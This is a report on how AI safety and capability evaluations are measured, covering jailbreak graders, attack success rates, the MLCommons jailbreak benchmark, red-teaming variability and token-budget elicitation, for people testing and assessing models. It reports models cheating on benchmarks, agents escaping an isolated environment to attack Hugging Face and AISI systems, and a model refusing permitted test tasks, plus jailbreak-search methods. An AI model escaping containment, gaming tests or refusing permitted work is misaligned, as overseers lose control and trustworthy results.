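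However, newer studies don't support the idea that graders usually exaggerate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three general language models and a classifier trained to flag harmful answers. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 (83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (it flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers). Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of reported to actual harmful answers, so the classifier overcounted by about 17% on that sample. The three language models had precisions from 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of only 0.06 to 0.65, so their counts were at most about 80% of the true number.

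*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found the same problem in a more extreme form. Eight graders sorted the same responses into four classes, including compliance and evasion. Several small graders labeled compliant answers as evasion, and one found no compliance in 900 responses. That grader still agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of items, so anyone who looked only at the agreement rate might have trusted it. The reported compliance rate varied by a factor of 22 to 25 depending on the grader. Simply counting how often a grader uses each class would have exposed the fault.

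By contrast, Maple and colleagues found that their language-model graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The direction of the error depends on the grader, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the testers have compared the grader with human judges.

Tests that only count refusals can also overstate danger. A model asked about a nerve agent might explain how doctors treat exposure but not how to make the substance. A refusal test may count this answer as a failure, even though it puts nobody in more danger. Bin Safi recommends reporting the compliance rate next to the share of answers that weren't refusals. A large difference means the model often answers without complying.

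### The model and the product around it

Many safety tests send prompts straight to a model, but the public usually uses it through a product. Other programs in the product may screen prompts and answers, and the company may check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who keep asking for dangerous things. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A test of the model alone leaves out any such safeguards that are separate from it.

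If an attack works on the model alone 20% of the time and a filter independently blocks 90% of the harmful answers, the attack will work on the deployed product 2% of the time. Account checks reduce the danger further by limiting how often someone can try. According to Gray Swan, 4,508 people in its public red teaming sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or about once in 36 messages. Someone who has to send 36 suspicious messages from one account may well lose the account before succeeding.

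This argument is sound, but only within narrow limits. A prompt in code may get past the filter for the same reason that it gets past the model, in which case the failures aren't independent and the true rate is between 2% and 20%. The average of 36 messages also hides large differences in skill, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 people broke anything. And the argument doesn't apply to models that developers release for download, because users can run them without the filters. Products can also make a model more dangerous by giving it web search and other tools that a test of the model alone leaves out.

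### The reply from the lower-bound camp

People who treat scores as lower bounds can accept nearly all of this. A lower bound assumes correct scoring, and contamination, cheating and lucky selection are all ways of scoring incorrectly. The remedy is to score more accurately. The AI Security Institute has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can count how often a model uses them.

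Correcting the scoring doesn't make up for weak elicitation. If a model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 10 of those points came from cheating, the corrected score is 30%, but that is still only what the model did with a plain prompt. Claude Opus 4.8's CyBench results show both errors. Its first score included 11 cheated passes, and adding one instruction then produced 12 more clean solves than before.

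Cheating may be evidence of a dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A score obtained this way does not measure ability at the assigned task, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agents were less dangerous than their score suggested.

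Overestimates are also easier for testers to find afterwards than underestimates. When a model downloads an answer or crashes a server, the transcript usually contains the evidence, and a reviewer can correct the score months later. If a better scaffold would have doubled the score, the transcripts may contain no sign of it, and testers can find out only by building the scaffold and running the test again.

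## The view that standard benchmarks should remain the common measure

The case for keeping fixed, repeatable tests as the base of evaluation rests largely on their use in comparing models. Both views so far concern how far a score lies from a model's true ability or safety, but a company choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better. A test that is wrong by ten points can still show which is better if it is wrong by about the same amount for both. Fixed tests are also cheap enough to run on many models, and other people can check the results by rerunning the tests.

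According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a developer can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. An uplift study in which novices work through a safe stand-in for part of a biological weapons plot may take too many resources for developers to run one for every model. By contrast, one statistical study by CAISI covered 22 leading models on three benchmarks.

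Government bodies recommend benchmarks in fairly modest terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every aim of evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, calls automated tests a "practical foundation" for outside evaluators. It suggests using them for screening, alongside periodic human review.

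### Why red-team results are hard to repeat

Red teaming can find failures that a fixed list misses, but its results depend on who searched, for how long and with what access. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. The participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and the targets from plain chatbots to agents with tools. If a two-week exercise finds 30 failures in one model and a thirty-minute exercise finds three in another, the counts don't show which model is safer.

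Even the wording of the instructions affects how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team ran them all on the same five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Against GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were to look for physical harm in general and 5.3% when they asked for a ricin recipe, so a tester who used only the ricin version would have thought the model much safer.

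The evidence about examples is weaker than the evidence about the kind of harm. Some of the five originals had examples and others didn't, so other differences between them could explain the result. Also, the attackers were AI models, and people may respond to instructions differently. Still, Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, not much less than the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

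### Why attack success rates don't compare across studies

Maple and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies differ in their hazards, prompts, attacks, models, graders and scoring rules, which makes it hard to compare their attack success rates. They had this problem themselves when they couldn't reproduce some published rates. One study may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while another counts only answers that achieve the harmful aim.

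*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing choices can matter. An earlier study reported that a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG. But the study sampled 392 answers per request for Generation Exploitation and kept the most promising one, while it sampled only one answer for GCG. If each answer had even a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 would be about 98%.

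Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one answer as harmful. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different grader. That jailbreak may have been little more effective than repeating the plain request.

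Using the same number of attempts doesn't solve everything, because a grader can make different errors on different models. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, r the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate will average

r × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose that half of the answers from each of two models are harmful, and that a grader classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the grader flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the reported rate of harmful answers is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 60%, even though the models are equally safe. This problem affects fixed benchmarks too, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report grader errors separately for each model and each attack.

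### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, from October 2026, is an attempt to hold all these choices constant. It covers eleven hazards, such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons, with 24 prompts for each. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that got an unsafe answer from at least two. For each hazard, they then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most models had handled safely, and two people picked the final 24. This favours prompts that models usually refuse but sometimes answer, so the results don't estimate how often models fail on harmful requests in general.

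The attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. MLCommons sorts jailbreaks by how they work into eight categories, such as role-play and encoding, and implemented at least one from each. It tried different configurations of each attack on separate prompts and kept the most successful ones. It left one of the twelve implemented attacks out of the results because the graders couldn't handle it.

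Each model gets every request as written and in one or more versions disguised by a jailbreak. The *resilience gap* is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share under attack. The team tested eight models with downloadable weights, chosen mainly by download count. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers that Maple and colleagues report for some of the hazards.

| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
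|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

The rates of unsafe answers about violent crimes and sexual content are nearly the same under attack. Comparison with the plain requests shows that the jailbreaks caused most of the unsafe answers about violent crimes and, on balance, none of those about sexual content. The samples are small, though. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests per hazard, so 1.56% is just three of 192 answers.

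The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those larger models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or they may not have understood the disguised request. The graders may also have missed harmful answers in unusual formats. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right.

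The team checked the graders against human labels on 859 answers. Nine people labeled the same 40 answers and agreed well on which were unsafe (a reliability of 0.88), but one person labeled the rest. The graders passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

Those error rates can't have applied to the benchmark as a whole. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report 37.9% of answers as unsafe even if all of them were safe, but the benchmark reported only 18.65% under attack. The 859 answers were presumably harder to grade than most. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the results, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise. They consider the graders stable enough to rank models against a reference model, but that holds only if the graders make similar errors on each model.

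The benchmark's makers also state that it leaves out multi-turn conversations, images, agents with tools, changes to a model's weights, and attackers who adapt to the model's answers. A buyer can at least see which attacks a good grade doesn't cover.

### Comparing a new model with one already judged safe

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar use of capability scores, which it calls a *relative capability assessment*. Suppose a developer has judged a model that scored 60 on a biology benchmark to be safe without special safeguards. If a new model scores 50, the developer can argue that it is safe too. This argument may hold even if the benchmark understates what both models can do.

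Write g_old and g_new for the amounts by which the test understates the two models. The new model is really the weaker one if

50 + g_new < 60 + g_old.

If a new model scores 50 on a test and an old one scores 60, and the test understates both by 20, their true abilities are 70 and 80, so the test ranks them correctly. If it understates the new model by 25 and the old one by 10, their true abilities are 75 and 70, and the new model is more capable despite its lower score. The argument for using the test to compare models therefore assumes that it understates both by about the same amount, or at least that the difference between the two errors is smaller than the difference between the scores. The argument would fail if, for example, the new model gained much more than the old one from a larger token budget.

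The forum lists precautions that make equal errors more likely. Testers should use the same prompting techniques on both models, look for contamination, and check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. But treating both models identically can also make the errors unequal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers the same way, yet points out that testers learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that suits it badly. Testers may have to use different prompts to give two models an equally good chance.

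If a new model can do something of a different kind, such as operate a computer, the Frontier Model Forum also wants experts to judge whether that ability changes the risk, even when the model scores lower on the usual tests.

The forum thinks a modest rise above the reference model may be acceptable when both are far from a dangerous level. But small rises can add up if a developer compares each model only with the one before. Ten rises of 3 points, for example, make a rise of 30. Developers can avoid this by always comparing new models with the same reference, or by deciding in advance how large a rise, or how long an interval, will trigger deeper testing.

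The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a comparison of this kind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have independent experts assess a model unless they have shown it to be comparably safe to a reference model, or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. If the original judgement about the reference model was wrong, the mistake can carry over to every model compared with it.

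### What benchmarks can still answer

Benchmarks are also good at showing change. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects with little in common. This lets Epoch AI combine them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It considers the index's trend very useful for detecting whether progress has sped up. Even if every score were too low by the same 15 points, a change from 5 points of progress a year to 10 would still be visible.

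It isn't clear why the scores move together. Models may have a general ability, comparable to IQ in humans, or companies may work on many subjects before each release. If the second explanation is right, a high index is weak evidence of ability in subjects that companies neglect. Epoch AI also worries about "benchmaxxing", in which a developer raises benchmark scores without improving the underlying abilities as much. A developer with few resources might concentrate on popular subjects such as coding, and its models would then look closer to the leaders than they are.

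Epoch AI doesn't treat benchmarks as limits on what a model can do. If a model could get better at a task through repeated attempts, tests before release would miss that improvement. Epoch AI tests for such learning with EBR-bench, in which models play a long strategy game repeatedly, and so far has found little or none.

### Saturated tests and training targets

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told the news site Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 it considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells an alternative to benchmarks, but Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* also quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests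 meant to be challenging for years are saturated in months.

A saturated benchmark can't reliably compare the top-scoring models, because two models that both score 98 may differ greatly on harder work. It can still show that a much weaker model is well behind the leaders. Training on published questions is more damaging, because it can raise any model's score without making the model better at anything else.

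One reply is to keep the test items private. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and plans to take future requests from its private question set. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with image analysis, which it expects to reduce contamination. But secrecy weakens one of the main arguments for benchmarks, that anyone can rerun them. MLCommons tries to preserve some of that benefit by letting authorised auditors and researchers examine the full records.

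Benchmark makers can also update their tests, and MLCommons plans regular updates with new attack techniques. However, scores from different versions can't be directly compared. The average resilience gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and graders all changed. Concordia AI's platform had the same problem when it changed versions.

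Harder tasks separate top models again for a while. In June 2026 the testing lab Irregular released a benchmark that requires models to run code on a remote machine, gain greater access and reach a restricted network. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses math problems that are unsolved when it sets them, so models can't have memorised the solutions.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, standardises the method of searching for attacks rather than the list of attacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it split known jailbreaks into parts and had a program recombine the parts into several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. In July 2026, $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every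 area tested, and under $300 was enough to break Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

A difference that large is useful to a buyer even if the dollar figures are rough. But the figures are estimates for a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor. For some models, adding an expert who could learn from successful attacks produced about ten times as many of these jailbreaks.

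## How much measured ability rises with better elicitation

The search argument shows that a score can be too low, but not by how much. A ranking based on such scores is reliable only if they are all too low by about the same amount. Experiments published in 2026 measured how much models improve when testers let them work for much longer. The models did considerably better at hacking and very hard math, but hardly any better on a medical benchmark. On several benchmarks, newer models gained more than older ones.

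*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) gives a compact list of what a capability score depends on. It defines the score as

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B),

the average success rate of model M when it follows procedure π, such as answering once or answering several times and voting. D is the mix of tasks, I is the information the model can see, E is the environment it works in, H is the scaffold and B is the budget. Only M is the model and only D is the test. Everything else is a choice about elicitation.

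### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

In the older cases, better prompts and scaffolds revealed hidden ability. Adding one sentence to the prompt more than quadrupled an OpenAI model's arithmetic score in 2022, and a better scaffold raised the share of buffer overflows that GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 100%. Gains of that size now seem harder to find, at least in software.

In February 2026, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* compared two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, with METR's own plain scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, extra copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned them for their own models.

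METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how much each comparison depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens (words or pieces of words), so it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

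The products may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could make the agents moderately better. So a better scaffold than METR's may well exist, but a tester can't get one just by switching to a popular product.

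A poorly fitting set-up can lower a model's score more than a polished one raises it. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a review of 6,390 transcripts (logs of everything an agent wrote and did). They came from nine unnamed models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, that had each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. One model, which AISI calls B4, refused to take part in about 30% of its attempts and entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers. Because the scaffold allowed unlimited submissions, these runs went on for around 800 messages each, and B4 called the tool 60,000 times across its 710 attempts. Every refused attempt counted in the pass rate as a failure to hack.

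The refusals probably weren't spread at random, so a tester probably can't correct for them by dividing B4's success rate per attempt by 0.7 (which would turn 21% into 30%, for example). AISI examined ten tasks that none of the nine models had solved, and B4 had run almost no code on seven of them. The other models tried those ten tasks and failed, so the refusals may not have lowered B4's score much there, though they may have lowered it a lot on other tasks. AISI thinks B4's pass rate might have been much higher without the refusals, but it didn't fix the fault and rerun the tests, so the size of the effect is unknown.

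Other models had milder problems. Three used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although an agent following the scaffold's instructions would have used one nearly every time. They often declared a task impossible or wrote out instructions for a user to follow. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to "high". The newest models from the two developers almost never gave up on tasks this way, but one of them still triggered a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts.

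Such checks are cheap. AISI paid about £30 to have a language model search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. METR read transcripts and found that its own scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained a stray space or line break.

### Longer runs

Testers limit how long an agent may work, partly to save money. Until late 2025 the limits made little difference, because most models lost track of what they were doing or got stuck well before reaching them. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed for hacking tasks. AISI and the testing lab Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual limit, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used a tool that condensed the earlier part of a long run.

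The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after their token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million, already a generous limit, would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued that far, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens per attempt to gain another 25 points.

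The March results covered only hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June paper by AISI researchers, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in other fields. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The researchers changed the usual procedure in three ways. They set budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, though a second model ended the run if the answers kept repeating. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the scaffold reported to the model whether each answer was right or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

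The table shows how many points the average score rose between the highest budget in common use and the budget in the experiment. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which allows a rough comparison between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
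| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points with a budget only 37% larger than usual. Per tenfold increase in budget, that is almost as fast as the rise on FrontierMath. SWE-Bench Pro scores stayed close to flat, which fits METR's finding that Opus 4.5 gained little from a fourfold budget increase on software tasks. The two large gains are averages over models that seem to have differed a lot, since the reported spread is nearly as large as the gain in both cases. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems.

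AISI's July synthesis of this work, *More compute, more capability*, gives larger figures. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on math and academic questions. AISI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the 22% figure comes from the June runs, it must be relative, because the total gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens upwards was only 11.9 points. The 25% figure is probably relative too, in which case a model that scored 66% with the larger budget would have scored about 53% with the smaller one.

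The July figure for software is also consistent with the small gains in the table, because it starts from a much lower budget. TerminalBench's published time limits allow from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and most of the improvement apparently happens within that range, so two testers could both follow normal practice and get quite different scores.

A *capability curve* shows the score at every budget instead of just one. The June team used a simple test of whether a curve had levelled off at the largest budget, or cap:

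g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the score in percentage points. If g is below 1, the score is rising by less than a point for each tenfold increase. A rise from 60.0 to 60.2 over the last doubling, for instance, gives 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7, which counts as level. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in AISI's hacking data were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

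AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model that gives medical advice can't check its work this way. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy, offers some support for AISI's view. A higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens and changed the score by −1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to 0.7. That is a very small increase in tokens, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a much larger one.

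METR noted in a July 2026 guide to capability metrics that curves of this kind can overstate the gain from a larger budget. Testers usually plot them from long runs by noting when each success came. But an agent that expects to have 50 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, whereas one that has only a million would get straight to work. The curve would then understate how well agents do on small budgets. METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

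An agent can fail a task because its token budget is too small. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to writing 115,000 tokens passed only 1 of 48 construction tasks (2%), because it used up the tokens before it had built anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62 (52%). The first result alone would normally suggest that the agent can't do the work.

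### Why the longest tasks fail first

For the July synthesis, AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum grew roughly as the time a skilled human would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

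A token cap causes failures mainly on the longest tasks, which are the ones that determine a time horizon. If an agent needs 2 million tokens for each hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million won't affect a ten-minute task, but it will stop every task longer than 75 minutes, however capable the agent is. AISI saw this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

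AISI also estimated how the time horizon on its hacking tasks depends on the token budget, using a success rate of 80% instead of the less strict 50% that is usual. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The horizon therefore rose sevenfold while the budget rose twentyfold. If longer tasks need proportionally more tokens, then either the models were also failing for other reasons or AISI had too few long tasks to show the full gain.

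The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had earlier estimated, from tests with 2.5 million tokens, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before the July synthesis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the earlier trend were steeper by the same amount, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods, but a government that planned around the slower trend would have much less time than it thought.

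### Larger gains for newer models

The trend is steeper at larger budgets because newer models benefit more from the extra tokens. The June team examined why newer models did better on its five benchmarks and AISI's hacking tasks. On all six, newer models solved more tasks at least twice in repeated attempts. On all but HealthBench, they also solved the tasks they could solve more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six.

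The Frontier Model Forum describes relative capability assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with an older one already judged safe. These comparisons are less reliable when the new model gains more from a larger budget. With a small budget, the two may look about equally capable even though the new one would be well ahead with a large budget. Giving both models the same budget doesn't prevent this, because the test can still underestimate the new model more than the old one.

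Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens on some benchmarks, but not on all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports the rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain from extra tokens, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Outside the hacking tasks, each correlation is based on only six models.

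A new model can also score higher on average while doing worse on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. If a risk assessment depends on one particular skill, a higher average score doesn't show that the new model is better at it.

The June team recommends comparing models at equal budgets, across a wide range of budgets. METR considers a single score good enough when it barely changes across reasonable levels of spending, but not when it keeps rising as spending increases.

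### Repeated attempts and the perfect selector

A tester can also give a model more chances to answer. In the June experiment, the share of tasks with at least one correct answer exceeded the share solved on the first submission by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points for models that received feedback on whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 for models that didn't.

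A hacker gets that kind of feedback automatically, but a novice with a question about chemistry usually doesn't. Even without feedback, the June team gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

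The team also tried splitting the same total budget among ten separate runs. When one success in ten runs counted as a pass, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only 2.8 points on each of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less than older ones. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one, so a tester who relied on many short attempts would underestimate those three in particular.

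Grading errors may account for part of the HealthBench gain. A small language model graded the answers, and its marks differed from those of two stronger graders by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The team argues that the errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. That would be true of an average, but counting the best of ten runs favours answers that the grader marked too generously. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so grading errors can't explain the gain there.

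*The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for repeated attempts. Most of the team works at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models. They collected ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised that to 88.8%, and picking the best of all the answers would have raised it to 95.2%.

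The 82% is therefore the average reduction in the error rate, not a share of performance. The gain in accuracy is 12.8 points. Averaging error reductions gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that were already nearly solved. A rise from 97.4% to 100% on a set of Python problems counts as a 100% reduction, while a rise from 40.8% to 74.2% on TerminalBench counts as only 56%. Reaching 95.2% also costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model.

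A more serious problem is that someone has to pick the right answer. Fowler and colleagues assume a judge that does this without mistakes and at no cost. They list this as a critical caveat, but they also describe the gains as achievable today. Such a judge would give even random guessers a nearly perfect score. GPQA Diamond, one of their benchmarks, consists of science questions with four options each. If 21 programs each picked an option at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75^21, or 99.8%, of the questions, and the judge would give them credit for all of those. The models reach 100% under the same rule. They are far better than random guessers, since the best of them scores 94% alone, but the gain from 94% to 100% doesn't show that anyone could pick out the right answers without already knowing them.

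Results are mixed when selection is realistic, meaning that it doesn't use the answer key. On *InfoOrgBench*, choosing the best of three runs with the answer key added 4.5 points, but a majority vote added only 0.5 and merging the runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2. METR cites research in which voting and automatic ranking stopped helping after several hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept growing. But a small pilot by the June team suggests that a language model can recover much of the gain on some benchmarks.

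Fowler and colleagues correct for the luck involved in choosing the best of several noisy scores. When the best model is chosen for each question, their correction lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, but on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, accuracy falls from 53.6% to 49.1%. Their results describe an ideal manager choosing among 21 models, so they don't show how much any one of those models was underestimated.

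None of these experiments changed the models themselves, as fine-tuning would. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training and can remove refusals like B4's. Testers also use it to check for hidden abilities. The 2026 curves therefore leave out a method available to anyone with a copy of the model.

### What thorough testing costs

A single run with a high token or turn limit is fairly cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost under $1 for easy tasks and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The expense comes from repeating runs. At $10 each, ten attempts at 71 tasks would cost $7,100 per model, and a tester comparing several prompts or scaffolds would pay that for each one.

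Irregular proposes measuring the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 runs at $1 each produce one success, 100 runs at $5 produce 25, and 100 runs at $20 produce 30. The cost per success is $100, then $20, then about $67. Very small budgets waste money on runs that end too early, and very large ones waste it on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found in their data that the cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. The power electronics agent shows the initial fall, since doubling its budget cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of 8 to 14.

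Stopping at the bottom of the dip makes sense for a company that wants cheap results, but it is too early for a tester who wants to know the most a model can do, because a well-funded attacker may need only one success and won't mind paying $67 for it.

Token counts are a crude measure of effort. *Transect* (2026) broke down token use in one long run in which an agent wrote a research paper. The agent spent about 22,000 tokens on coming up with ideas, while the helper agents that handled citations used about 5 million, so the total doesn't measure how much thinking went into the research.

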